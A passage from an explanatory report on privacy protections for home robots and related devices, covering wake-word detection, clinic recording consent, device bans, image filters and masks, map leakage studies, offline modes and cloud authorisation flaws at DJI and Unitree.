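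All of these controls were announced well before customers could try them. On 30 April, 1X (2026) said its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production, but the robots were going to its research lab and internal home testing, with customer shipments "planned for 2026". SMARTmania later reported that employees had received the first robots for home trials and that some American customers should get theirs before the end of the year. OODA Loop gives December 2026 as the planned date and says 1X has not specified which functions will work autonomously at launch.

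Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile of the company, instead describes "initial consumer deployments" as already under way. That may refer to the robots in employees' homes or to a few early customers. None of these accounts describes an independent test of NEO's no-go zones, approval step or blurring in a customer's home, so the evidence for these features still comes from the company and its chief executive.

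1X also makes few binding promises to buyers at the pre-order stage. Its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe all product information on its site as a "general illustration" and disclaim any warranty that the robot will match it. Buyers must accept separate terms of sale when they complete an order, and those could contain firmer promises.

The need for remote sessions may shrink. In January 2026, 1X presented a model that generates a short video of how a task should look and converts it into movements. The company hopes this will replace much of the experts' work. SMARTmania reports that the model took 12 seconds of computing to plan 5 seconds of movement and struggled with pouring. Until such models improve, a robot whose owner blocks every remote session may be able to do only basic chores.

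### Listening for a wake word

A voice assistant's microphone is always on, but the device is supposed to save or send speech only after it detects a wake word such as "Alexa". Until then, it keeps a short stretch of audio in a buffer, a small memory that new sound constantly overwrites.

*Hey Siri* (2017), by Apple's Siri Team, describes a detector for that spoken phrase. The software cuts sound into slices of a hundredth of a second. A neural network examines about 0.2 seconds of sound at a time and estimates which speech sound it contains. The software combines these estimates into a score for how closely the sequence matches the whole phrase, and the phone responds if the score passes a threshold. On an iPhone, a small network runs constantly on a low-power processor and wakes the main processor for a more accurate check. If someone narrowly misses the threshold, the phone becomes more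 sensitive for a few seconds in case they try again.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses, in which the device ignores someone who has said the wake word, but increases false acceptances, in which it activates when nobody has said it. The table uses assumed error rates to illustrate the effect over 30 days in a hypothetical household that produces 6 hours of speech a day, including television, and gives 20 commands a day.

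| Detector | False acceptances per hour | Share of commands missed | Accidental activations | Missed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 0.1 | 2% | 18 | 12 |
| High threshold | 0.01 | 8% | 1.8 | 48 |
| Low threshold with a second check | 0.01 | about 4% | 1.8 | 24 |

The second check is assumed to reject 90% of the false acceptances and 2% of the real commands that reach it. It removes as many accidental activations as the high threshold but causes half as many misses. If this check runs on a server, it can use a larger and more accurate model than a small speaker can run, but the audio has already left the home by the time the server rejects it.

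The less often people use a voice assistant, the larger the share of its recordings that are accidental. With the low threshold, the household above makes 588 successful requests in 30 days, so its 18 accidental activations account for 3% of recordings. A household that gives only one command a day has the same 18 accidental activations but about 29 successful requests, so the share is 38%. People who rarely use a voice assistant therefore have the most to gain from switching off its microphone.

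In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured accidental activations by playing 134 hours of television programmes near popular smart speakers, in two rounds. In some cases, speakers activated by accident 0.95 times per hour, or 1.43 times per 10,000 words. On some devices, a tenth of these activations lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture a sentence or two of conversation.

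At that rate, 6 hours of speech a day would produce about 171 accidental activations in 30 days, nearly ten times the 18 in the example. Television is convenient for testing because researchers can replay it identically, but it has more people talking and more continuous dialogue than most kitchens. Manufacturers can also change detectors and thresholds through updates. The figures show that wake words often failed on the smart speakers of that time, but a current device would need a new test.

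Conversational robots may drop the fixed wake word. 1X says in its launch post that NEO recognises when someone is addressing it, so that it "listens and responds only when appropriate". But to decide whether "could you get the door?" is meant for the robot or for a flatmate, software has to process the sentence and perhaps the surrounding conversation. Doing without a wake word may be more convenient than repeating a name, but it makes it less clear to the household when the robot is listening.

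### Asking before recording in a clinic

Some limits depend on a person agreeing each time. AI note-takers in clinics record a consultation, transcribe it and draft a note for the clinician to correct. They can spare a doctor from typing during the visit, but they also record whatever the patient reveals and the voices of anyone else in the room, such as a partner or an interpreter.

Laws differ on who must consent to a recording. California generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, while US federal law and many other states require the consent of only one participant. In those states, a clinic might lawfully record without asking the patient, although its professional duties or its own policy may still require it to ask. Nobody asks for the consent of relatives the patient talks about, who are rarely in the room.

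Patients can become less willing to consent when they are told more. Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed about a hundred patients at a New York health system. About 82% were willing to consent after receiving basic information, but only about 55% were willing when the explanation covered the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. The sample was small, and patients may act differently when a doctor is waiting than they say they would in a survey. Still, a gap this wide suggests that many people who agree after a one-sentence question would refuse if they knew more.

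A longer explanation takes time from a short appointment, which partly defeats the purpose of the software. Clinics could send the details in advance and ask a brief question at the appointment. Patients also need to believe that refusing won't affect their care, and some may find it hard to refuse a doctor whose help they need.

A proposed class action filed in November 2025 accuses Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, of recording consultations with software from the company Abridge without patients' permission. The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, says that nobody asked him for consent but that his medical record contained a statement that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. The complaint alone can't establish whether these allegations are true, but consent is difficult to verify in any system that adds a standard consent statement to each note, because the statement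 looks the same whether or not anyone asked the patient.

Software can require the clinician to press a consent button before recording starts. This makes clinicians less likely to forget to ask, but the software records only that they pressed the button. A separate confirmation from the patient, on a tablet for example, would be better evidence of consent.

Pausing a recording lets a patient keep one subject out of it while agreeing to the rest. A pause normally stops the recording until someone resumes it, but doesn't delete earlier speech. If a patient mentions domestic violence and then asks for a pause, the clinician would have to delete the disclosure from both the audio and the transcript, and check that the draft note doesn't repeat it.

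The clinician can also undo a pause by accident, for example by summarising the private discussion after the recording resumes. If they forget to resume recording, the draft may omit a change of medication. Pausing before raising a sensitive subject can avoid some of these problems, but patients often bring such subjects up without warning. The pause button is also usually just a software mute, so putting the recording phone outside the room would be more certain, though less practical during an examination.

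### Excluding devices from whole sites

A site manager can ban a recording device from the site instead of judging each recording. This protects everyone inside without requiring their consent or the manufacturer's cooperation. The ban depends on guards recognising the device, which has become harder now that cameras fit into ordinary-looking glasses.

Bans on courtroom photography predate smart glasses. Rule 53 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure bars photography in the courtroom during proceedings, and section 41 of the Criminal Justice Act 1925 makes it an offence to take photographs in court in England and Wales. Both provisions cover photographs taken with smart glasses, although neither mentions the devices. They restrict taking pictures, so a court needs an additional order to stop people from wearing the glasses.

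In February 2026, during a Los Angeles trial about harm from social media, Judge Carolyn Kuhl told anyone who had recorded with AI glasses to delete the material or face contempt of court, CNBC reported. The order relies on people admitting what they have recorded. The recording light on Meta's glasses would be of limited help to court staff, since on newer models it doesn't signal every image. Collecting the glasses at the entrance is stricter, but it can leave people with prescription lenses unable to see properly unless they have brought a spare pair.

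Military rules can apply to the person or to the place. In January 2026 the US Air Force updated its dress rules to bar airmen from wearing smart glasses with photo, video or AI functions while in uniform. The ban applies wherever they are in uniform, but it does not cover civilian visitors to a base. Rules for secure rooms used for classified work apply to the place, and generally bar unauthorised personal devices no matter who carries them.

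Cars pose a similar problem on a larger scale, because they carry several cameras and a mobile connection past the gate. Reuters reported in March 2021 that China's military had barred Tesla cars from its complexes over concerns about their cameras. Elon Musk responded that Tesla would be shut down if it used its cars to spy. That is a reason to trust Tesla's intentions, but it doesn't address the risk of an intruder gaining access to the cars' data. In February 2026, Poland's military barred Chinese-made cars from protected military sites and prohibited staff from connecting official phones to such cars.

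China has also tried to limit what cars collect in the first place. Its trial provisions on automotive data security took effect on 1 October 2021. Article 6 "advocates" processing data inside the car and starting each drive with collection off unless the driver has chosen otherwise. It does not require either, although people sometimes describe the no-collection default as a ban. Other parts of the provisions are binding. If a car records people outside it without being able to ask their permission, and the data leaves the car, the company must anonymise it. The provisions also classify location and traffic data about military zones as "important data", which companies must store in China and assess for risks.

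In April 2024, an industry association and a national cybersecurity body published a list of 76 car models that had met four data requirements in testing, including no default collection of cabin data. Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y were among them, and Tesla then said that local authorities had lifted restrictions on its cars. A default for the cabin does not switch off the exterior cameras, which a car needs for driver assistance. A base commander worried about pictures of the buildings would therefore still have reason to keep the car outside the gate, far enough away that its cameras can't see over the fence.

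## Filtering images and maps before they are shared

A household that allows a robot's camera into a room can still limit what the robot shares. Software can blur a picture, cover particular objects in it or replace it with a map before a remote operator, cloud service or training archive receives it. For example, 1X has promised to blur people in what NEO's remote operator sees. Such a filter protects only against whoever receives the filtered version. A filter on the robot can keep the clear picture in the home, but one on a company's server runs after the company has already received that picture.

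Filters follow two basic designs. A whole-image filter degrades the whole picture in the same way. It doesn't have to recognise anything, but it removes detail that the robot or its remote operator may need. A masking filter searches each picture for chosen objects, such as faces or bank cards, and covers only those. Everything else stays sharp, including any private object that the software fails to recognise.

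### Degrading the whole image

Companies use remote operators partly because software can't recognise every object in a home, and a masking filter would fail on some of the same objects. *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler, Huang and colleagues, 2015) therefore tested filters that don't need to recognise objects. It was one of the first experiments on how much a remote operator needs to see.

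The researchers began by asking 50 people what would worry them about a remotely steered robot at home. Before the survey had mentioned privacy, 22 people raised it and 18 raised harm to people or property. These concerns conflict, because limiting what the operator sees may make accidents more likely. In later questions, respondents worried more about bank statements than jewellery, and more about bedrooms and bathrooms than kitchens. Much of the most sensitive information is text, such as credit card numbers, so the researchers looked for filters that make text unreadable.

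| Filter | What it does | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it | Colours and rough shapes |
| Edges | Draws only the boundaries between areas that look different | Outlines, sometimes including large letters |
| Superpixels | Groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and gives each group its average colour | Object shapes and familiar colours |
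| Colour-skewed superpixels | Does the same, then shifts each hue to the opposite side of the colour wheel | Object shapes and shading |

In a Gaussian blur, the weight of a neighbouring pixel at distance *r* is proportional to exp(−*r*²/2σ²), where σ sets the strength of the blur. The researchers found that σ had to be about 5 pixels to make most of the text in their pictures illegible. At that setting, a pixel 5 pixels away still counts 61% as much as the central one, so thin pen strokes merge into the paper and the outlines of objects smear. Superpixels, which are groups of pixels, avoid this smearing because they tend to follow the boundaries of objects.

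In a second survey, 47 people saw nine household objects, both unfiltered and through each filter. For every object, they were significantly less concerned when the filter was colour-skewed superpixels than when it was blur or edges. One respondent noted that a card seen through the superpixel filters was still recognisable as a credit card but revealed nothing more.

People who saw the unfiltered credit card were also more concerned than those in the first survey, who had only read the words "credit card". Customers who choose privacy settings from a list may therefore underestimate how much they will mind. When asked whether they would show clearer pictures to improve the remote operator's work, 59% said they would under some conditions, such as keeping certain rooms or objects hidden. Another 19% agreed without conditions, and 16% refused.

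### Steering a robot through a filter

Butler and colleagues then had 18 people steer a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms. The robot stood behind a barrier in the same room, and participants wore headphones that masked its noise. They had four minutes to pick up three objects from a table and put them in a box. Each person worked with three views, in varying order:

- The clean view showed the camera picture and a three-dimensional scan without any filter.
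- The obscured view applied colour-skewed superpixels to the picture. It also removed colour from the scan and everything except the objects on the table.
- The box view replaced each object with a plain rectangular block.

After each round, participants took a quiz about what they had seen, such as whether the table held medication or political literature. They then controlled the robot again, this time with instructions to learn as much as possible for the quiz.

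The number of objects people put in the box did not differ significantly between the obscured and clean views (*p* = 0.72). People trying to spy gave much poorer answers about private items through the obscured view than through the clean one (*p* < 0.001). Participants found the obscured view slightly harder to use, by 0.67 points on a rating scale, but rated it 2.06 points better for privacy during the spying task.

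The spying task matters because a remote operator can handle objects as well as watch them. Participants pushed objects around to expose their labels, squeezed them to find out whether they were fabric and held them up to the camera. This doubled their quiz scores with the clean view, but the gains with the obscured and box views were not significant. The obscured view prevented participants from inspecting objects close up by blacking out anything that came too near the camera.

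The box view was hard to use at first, but participants got much better with it over the session. A filter that looks impractical in a first trial may therefore suit a remote operator who does the job every day. Some of the improvement might have come from learning about the objects, and the study design could not separate this from skill with the controls.

The evidence on privacy is stronger than the evidence on usefulness. With 18 people and scores between zero and three, the test could easily miss a moderate loss of performance, so *p* = 0.72 does not show that the two views work equally well. The study also covered only one task. Superpixels may be good enough for moving a bottle but useless for checking whether a pan is clean or reading a washing label. The researchers did not measure how often a filter led to accidental damage, although damage was among the most common worries in their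 survey. Most participants were young, and few came from the older and disabled groups who might be the first to want such a robot.

### Lowering the resolution

A camera can also hide detail by recording fewer pixels. In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked 62 people which resolution would protect a face or an identity card. Most accepted pictures of 32 × 32 pixels or fewer, and for stronger protection they tended to choose 16 × 16 or fewer. They also preferred a camera that records low-resolution pictures to software that degrades sharp ones afterwards.

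A fixed resolution hides less as the robot gets closer. An object of width *s* at distance *d* covers about *Ns*/(2*d* tan(θ/2)) pixels across, where *N* is the picture's width in pixels and θ is the camera's field of view. With a 90-degree lens and a picture 32 pixels wide, a face 16 centimetres across covers less than one pixel at 3 metres but more than six at 40 centimetres. To keep the face at the same number of pixels, the resolution has to fall in proportion to the distance. A blur of fixed strength also hides less up close, which is why Butler's participants held labels up to the camera.

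In a second survey by Huang and colleagues, people's preferences followed this pattern. The 149 participants saw frames from a robot's drives past faces, passports, credit cards and private chats, and chose the highest resolution at which a picture no longer contained private information. The most common choice was 32 × 32 when the robot was more than 3 metres away and 16 × 16 at about a metre. At less than half a metre, choices moved further towards 8 × 8. When participants were asked only whether the information was recognisable, their preferences hardly changed until the robot came within half a metre.

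The researchers propose letting users set a rule that lowers the resolution as the robot gets closer. The survey answers are a weak basis for the exact limits, because they show what looks private to respondents with an average age of 27. Software trained on coarse pictures might recognise more than the respondents can. Coarse pictures can also make it harder for a robot to label the objects around it and find its way.

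The proposed rule is also easier to bypass than a fixed low-resolution sensor. An intruder cannot recover detail that a 16 × 16 pixel sensor never recorded, but a camera that changes its resolution with distance must be able to record sharp pictures, so its limit is set in code. *SoK* describes a stricter proposal, in which optics and analogue electronics discard unneeded information before the camera produces any digital data. No viewable picture ever exists, but the hardware suits only the task it was built for.

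A trained filter is designed to remove less. *Privacy-Preserving Robotic Perception for Object Detection in Curious Cloud Robotics* describes a neural network that processes a robot's pictures before they go to an outside company's object detector. It learns to keep the features the detector needs and obscure everything else. This can work well for a robot that always uses the same detector. If the robot changes tasks, the filter may remove features that the new task requires.

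### How often a mask can miss

A masking filter has to work on every frame. Suppose a detector misses a visible face in 1% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others. In a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second, the chance that the face is exposed at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the detector could miss only about one frame in 5,800.

In practice, a face detector's misses are rarely independent. Two frames recorded a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a face in one will probably miss it in the next. The causes of a miss, such as dim light, a turned head or a cupboard door that hides half the face, also last for a while.

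As a rough illustration, suppose that misses come in one-second blocks of 30 frames, and that each block has a 1% chance of being missed. A ten-second clip then has about a 10% chance of an exposure (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and the average is still three exposed frames per clip. Exposures are less frequent than in the independent case, but each lasts a full second, which is long enough for a remote operator to read a name.

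A detector can also miss the same person or object repeatedly throughout a home. If it does badly on people in wheelchairs or on bank letters with an unfamiliar design, one household may be exposed in almost every clip while its neighbours are hardly exposed. An average miss rate doesn't show this difference. Software can reduce brief misses by keeping the mask in place for a few frames after the detector loses a face, but this doesn't help if the detector never found the face.

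Even a mask that always covers a person's face may leave them identifiable. A remote operator who knows that two people live in a home can probably tell them apart by height and clothing.

### A guarantee for masked video

Most masking systems come with no stated probability that they will work. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that calculates this probability while the robot is recording. A user writes a rule, for example that no face may be visible when a person is in view. An object detector searches each frame for the objects named in the rule and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1.

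Detectors are often overconfident, so the method first runs the detector on images with known contents and records its errors. A statistical technique called conformal prediction then uses these errors to convert a confidence score into a lower bound on the probability that a detection is correct.

The method then multiplies the guarantee for the video so far by the bound for the new frame to get the new guarantee. In the researchers' example, adding a frame with a bound of 0.70 to a video with a guarantee of 0.80 lowers the guarantee to 0.56. If the result is below the user's threshold, the software covers more objects and recalculates. It needs to store only the current guarantee, so checking a frame takes no longer late in a video than at the start.

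In one demonstration, a robot in a private home had to hide people, laptops and medication, with a threshold of 0.80. It finished with a guarantee of 0.81, which allows up to a 19% chance that something on the list was visible at some point. A household may find that uncomfortably high. A robot that drove outdoors and hid faces, number plates and road-name signs finished with a guarantee of 0.84.

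A high guarantee is harder to keep over a long video because misses accumulate across frames. To stay at 0.80 over 300 frames, the bound has to average about 0.9993 per frame. A cleaning visit can last more than an hour, and to stay at 0.80 over just one hour of video at 14 frames per second, the bound has to average about 0.999996 per frame.

The guarantee also assumes that the images used for calibration have the same distribution as those the robot will record, with a similar mix of rooms, lighting, camera angles and objects. If the researchers calibrate the detector in bright offices and the robot then enters a dim bedroom, the software still displays a guarantee, but the number no longer has a sound basis. The guarantee covers only listed objects, so with the list from the home demonstration, a bank letter on the table would stay visible without lowering the number. Choi and colleagues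 explain in the peer-reviewed version that calibration establishes a bound and does not directly improve performance.

The researchers separately measured the share of private objects that the method concealed. This success ratio averaged 0.97 on 125 test videos of 10 to 200 frames, which means that about three in every hundred private objects stayed visible. Each video was a series of unrelated still photographs, with pictures of people inserted at random positions. A person the detector misses is gone by the next frame, so the test can't measure how long someone would stay exposed in a home. On images from car dashboard cameras, the ratio was lower but stayed above 0.8.

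Results also depended on the detector. Processing one type of object in one frame took 69 milliseconds on a graphics processor (about 14 frames per second) and 159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor (about 6). Each type on the list adds time, so with three types, as in the home demonstration, the rates would fall to about 5 and 2 frames per second. A remote operator might struggle to steer at those rates.

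Masking more types of private objects also hides more of what the robot is allowed to see. This problem grew in tests with five or more types and was smaller with fewer. The outdoor robot drove identically with and without the masks, and it still stopped for pedestrians whose faces it had blurred.

### What a map gives away

A robot can avoid sharing pictures by sending derived data instead, such as a map or a list of obstacles. Amazon says that its Astro robot's map contains no images. But a map can reveal private facts that aren't marked on it.

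Some robots lack the computing power to work out their own position, so a server does it for them. *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (2026) studies a way to do this without sharing ordinary photographs. The method replaces both the robot's pictures and the server's reference pictures with obscured versions, such as ones that show only which regions are floor, wall or chair. The paper also warns that disguising a map's geometry does not automatically make the map private, because an attacker may be able to recover the original positions of its points.

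In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) measured what various maps and object descriptions reveal. They assume the robot can see and recognise everything in the home but sends out only what a task requires. The attacker receives all of that output and knows its format, as a cloud service would. The main experiment used 120 household scenes from the simulator AI2-THOR. The researchers trained the attacks on 80 scenes, used 20 to choose the best versions and tested those on the remaining 20.

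The navigation test used three maps, none of which named any objects. A metric map shows the free floor space with true distances and positions. A normalised map keeps the shape but removes the scale and the fixed starting point. A topological map shows only which places connect to which, like a diagram of an underground railway. In 1,000 trials, the simulated robot reached its destination every time with each map, and the average path length was the same for all three.

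To test whether a map could identify a scene, the researchers removed some details from a copy of the map and added noise. The attacker then had to match the copy to one of the 20 test scenes. In other attacks, the attacker tried to infer the room type and whether the scene contained a privacy-sensitive object. The researchers repeated the navigation and matching tests with 120 houses from ProcTHOR, a collection that includes multi-room homes.

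| Map | Correct match, AI2-THOR | Correct match, ProcTHOR | Room type, AI2-THOR | Private object, AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.736 | 0.928 |
| Normalised | 0.532 | 0.573 | 0.479 | 0.412 |
| Topological | 0.782 | 0.497 | 0.558 | 0.567 |
| Guessing | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.444 |

The matching columns show the share of correct matches. The other two show macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms and weights each category equally. For these columns, "guessing" means always choosing the most common answer.

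A company that sends metric maps could therefore switch to normalised ones and greatly reduce the risk of matching, with no measured loss in navigation. The choice between normalised and topological maps is less clear. The topological map contains less explicit information, yet the attacker matched it more often than the normalised map in AI2-THOR. In ProcTHOR the attacker matched the normalised map more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

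In the experiment, a topological map could reveal more than a normalised one, despite having less detail. The attacks compared features of each map after the researchers had added noise, and some simple features of a topological map, such as its number of places and loops, may have survived the noise better than detailed shapes did. An ideal attacker, unlike those in the experiment, would do at least as well with the normalised map, because the topological map can be calculated from it and so contains no extra information.

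Those simple features can be distinctive. If a topological map has one point for every reachable spot on a regular grid, the number of points reveals the floor area, even though the map contains no distances. Such counts are more distinctive for some homes than for others, which may be why the order changed between the two collections, but Xu and Ayday did not isolate the cause.

An unsafe map can also look safe if it is tested with a weak attack. In an early version of the test, the attacker used only part of the metric map and scored 0.405 on private objects, slightly worse than always choosing the most common answer. When the researchers let the attack use the full layout, the score rose to 0.928. Of the 33 combinations of attack and output they checked, 26 had originally used only part of the available information. A company that tests its own maps with a simple attack could easily miss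 the same leak.

### Hiding the target and rounding the obstacles

Xu and Ayday also tested a robot that has to reach a particular object. Telling a route-planning service that the robot is looking for a pill bottle reveals that the household has one. The robot can instead find the bottle using its own software and send the service only the region where the bottle is. In the experiment, this reduced the attacker's score for the type of target from 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot still reached its target in 99.5% of trials. Guessing would have scored about 0.005, so the region still revealed a little about the target, perhaps because some objects tend to be in particular places.

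This change did not protect information about the rest of the home. The service still received the layout it needed to plan a route, from which the attacker inferred the room type with a score of 0.644 and the presence of a private object with a score of 0.913. Both scores were the same whether the robot sent the target's name or its region. Picking up an object is also harder than reaching it, because the service would probably need to know the object's shape and orientation.

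For collision checking, the robot sent each obstacle as an unlabelled box with a position and size. The attacker could often tell what an object was from its box alone, with a score of 0.704 across about 90 types. Rounding every measurement to one decimal place lowered this score to 0.556, but it also lowered the collision checker's F1 score from 1.000 to 0.950. If the measurements are in metres, rounding can move the edge of a box by up to 7.5 centimetres, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

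The attacker identified the room type perfectly with both exact and rounded boxes, presumably because bathrooms and bedrooms have such different furniture arrangements. A designer therefore has to decide which fact to protect before choosing how to simplify the data. Rounding makes some sense for hiding what an object is, if the robot can leave more space around obstacles, but it is useless for hiding which room is the bedroom.

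None of these results shows that an attacker could identify a real home from its map. The matching test compared altered maps with maps made from the same original data. In practice, an attacker would need to match maps from separate visits, and someone may have moved a sofa or closed a door in between. Finding one home among thousands is also harder than finding one scene among 20. Both collections of scenes run on the same simulation software, and the tests used no physical robot.

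The risk could in one respect be greater in practice than in the experiment, where the attacker received only one output at a time. A service that plans a robot's routes every day could combine many maps, and a map that reveals little by itself might reveal more when combined with a list of obstacles from the same home.

### How mature these defences are

*SoK*, a review of 96 papers, finds that defences for robot privacy are sparse and fragmented. Each tends to protect one part of the robot or address one kind of leak. For example, a filter may cover faces in the camera feed while the robot sends an unprotected map of the same room to another service. The survey recommends protecting the whole path from sensing to action but does not identify a system that already does this.

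The survey also finds no shared benchmark or standard measure for comparing defences, and the studies of filters and maps lack one too. Choi's 0.97 is the share of listed objects that a filter concealed, so a high number means good protection, while Xu and Ayday's 0.970 is the share of maps that an attacker matched correctly, so it means the opposite. Neither can be compared with the quiz scores of Butler's participants. A manufacturer choosing between superpixels, masks and a normalised map would have to test all of them on its own robot.

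Few of the reviewed papers on defences measure how much a defence harms the robot's normal work, although many claim that it does not. A filter that hides a glass door or the edge of a stair from the robot could also cause an accident. Most of the evaluations took place in simulation, on existing datasets or on a small range of robots, so it is uncertain how well the defences would work with other cameras and in other homes.

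## Limits on sending, storing and reusing recordings

A filter changes the data a robot shares. With on-device processing, the robot does the computing itself and may not need to share the data at all. Once a recording reaches a company's server, its safety depends on who can open it, how long the company keeps it and what else the company does with it.

### Running a vacuum without the cloud

In October 2026, the Chinese drone maker DJI added an offline setting from its drones, called Local Data Mode, to its Romo 2 robot vacuum. MacRumors' *DJI Announces 'Local Data Mode' to Fly Drones Without Internet Connection* (2017) quotes a DJI manager who said customers had asked for more assurance about how the company handles their data.

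The owner turns the mode on under the security settings in DJI's app. The robot then stores and processes its map, images and other navigation data itself, according to T3's *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*. It can still avoid obstacles, run customised cleaning cycles and return to its dock. *DJI Romo 2* (Keller, 2026) explains that the robot no longer needs Wi-Fi because the phone controls it over Bluetooth.

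Set-up still requires the internet, because the owner has to create a login and the robot has to be online when it first maps the home. Neither T3 nor Keller gives a technical reason, and Keller suspects that DJI could have solved this differently. A server might help build the map, or DJI may have designed the set-up around an online account. Either way, the layout of the home may reach DJI before the owner can turn the mode on, and a map can reveal a good deal even without pictures. Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (2026) reports that customers can have DJI delete personal data they shared with it, so a cautious owner could ask for this right after set-up.

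Keller writes that all functions remain available offline. That is plausible for cleaning, but Bluetooth has a short range, so an owner at the office can't start the robot or look through its camera. DJI advertised the first Romo partly as a way to check on the home and talk to family while away. A robot that stays offline may also miss security updates, although an attacker on the internet can't reach it directly.

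T3 and Engadget both describe the mode as cutting the app's internet connection, which may not cut the robot's. DJI's promise that images stay on the robot covers both connections, but it depends on software that DJI can change. The owner can add a firmer limit by blocking the robot on the home router. If the robot still cleans, the owner loses little and no longer has to rely on DJI's setting to keep it off the home network.

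### Separating routine data from revealing data

Some manufacturers want data from their robots to diagnose faults, but not all of that data has to be sensitive. Boston Dynamics divides the data from its four-legged robot Spot into two streams. Performance metrics include how far the robot has walked, how often it has fallen and which faults it has detected, but exclude images, audio and detailed three-dimensional scans. Service logs contain raw sensor data and may include images and audio.

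The robot sends metrics whenever it has an internet connection, but it sends logs only if the customer has authorised this. Customers can also upload logs themselves for a particular repair. They can turn off image logging, but they have to do so before the robot records anything sensitive, because the setting applies when the data is collected.

The table compares these streams, and the data in Boston Dynamics' optional cloud service Orbit, with two kinds of data from Matic's cleaning robot.

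| Data | Pictures or sound | How a customer can stop it | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot performance metrics | No | A setting on Enterprise robots; no option on Explorer robots | As long as it needs them to improve Spot |
| Spot service logs | Possibly both | Not sending them | Six months after upload, unless it still needs them |
| Orbit cloud data | Possibly both | Not using the cloud version | Until up to 10 days after the account closes |
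| Matic usage data | No | Refusing at set-up | No fixed period |
| Matic voice commands | Sound | Not turning on the voice feature | No fixed period |

Customers can read the metrics but not the logs, which Boston Dynamics encrypts because they contain details of the robot's internal systems. The company advises customers to send only images and sound that they are comfortable sharing with its engineers, but this is hard to judge when they can't open the file. Turning off image logging in sensitive areas is safer than relying on memory of what the robot recorded.

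The metrics also carry some risk. They include the number of waypoints on the robot's map and how these connect. Xu and Ayday could often match a map to its scene when the map had little more detail than that. A factory that treats its layout as confidential would have reason to buy the Enterprise version and turn the metrics off.

A Spot robot kept off the internet can still send diagnostic data through its control tablet. Boston Dynamics requires customers to connect the tablet to the robot from time to time, which automatically copies the data to the tablet, and then to connect the tablet to the internet. A site that relies on isolation therefore has to control the tablet as well as the robot.

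Matic promises more but has several exceptions. In its policy summary, the company says that it collects no video or audio outside authorised support cases, but further down it describes an optional voice feature that sends sound out of the home. When the feature is on, the robot listens for "Hey Matic" and then sends the spoken command to Google in encrypted form. The summary may be accurate in the narrow sense that Google processes the sound for Matic, but a customer who reads only the summary would probably not expect spoken commands to leave the home. The robot interprets pointing gestures itself, so the picture stays in the home.

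Matic Robots also sends data through an encrypted cloud connection when customers choose to use the app away from home. Customers who refuse to share usage data lose little, since they only have to keep track of when to reorder mop rolls and dust bags. These exceptions are reasonable because most start switched off. But if a household turns on remote control, voice commands and usage data sharing, the robot may send out much more than the phrase "all processing occurs locally" suggests.

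### Checking the customer but not the robot

A server that passes data between robots and their owners has to check who is making each request (authentication) and whether that person is allowed to have what they request (authorisation). DJI's server did only authentication properly for the original Romo.

Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a customer trying to control his own DJI Romo vacuum remotely, gained access to roughly 7,000 robots around the world. He had used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to work out how the robot communicated. The server authenticated him as a customer but did not restrict him to his own device. DJI says two updates on 10 February 2026 fixed the problem.

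The server was missing a simple check. When an account asks for a robot's data, the server should look up which account owns that robot and refuse if the two don't match. Leaving out this check affects every connected robot, and owners can't fix it by being careful. A stronger password only makes it harder to impersonate a customer, so it wouldn't have stopped Azdoufal, who was already a customer.

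At launch, DJI had also advertised that owners needed two-factor authentication the first time they used the camera, and that it encrypted video in transit. Two-factor authentication is a second identity check. Encryption protects the video from interception, but not from someone to whom the server grants access. DJI also let owners turn the video function off completely, which would have been more useful if the robot, rather than the server, had enforced it.

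Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* describes a gap similar to DJI's at the Chinese robot maker Unitree, whose cloud service did not check that a logged-in customer owned the robot in question.

Data that stays in the home under Local Data Mode needs no such check. Keller thinks DJI introduced the mode partly in response to criticism of the flaw. Owners who use the camera remotely still depend on the server to perform the check correctly.

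### What Unitree's G1 sent, and to whom

In September 2025, the security company Alias Robotics reported that Unitree had deliberately built its G1 humanoid robot to send out data, whereas Azdoufal had found a mistake. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the robot connected to two outside servers within 5 seconds of starting and sent a report every 300 seconds without notifying its operator.

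The researchers intercepted the data inside the robot, at the point where its software passed it on for encryption. This let them read the reports, which contained:

- battery charge, voltages and temperatures
- the robot's orientation, and the force and temperature at every joint
- a list of which services were on, including voice and perception
- processor load and memory use

Nothing on this list is a picture or a recording, although the researchers call humanoids "surveillance Trojan horses" in the title of their case study. The robot streamed sound, video and laser scans between its internal programs. The researchers argue that these could also leave the robot, but say their limited inspection did not allow them to confirm it. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) likewise says only that the telemetry "could potentially include" audio, visual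 and spatial data.

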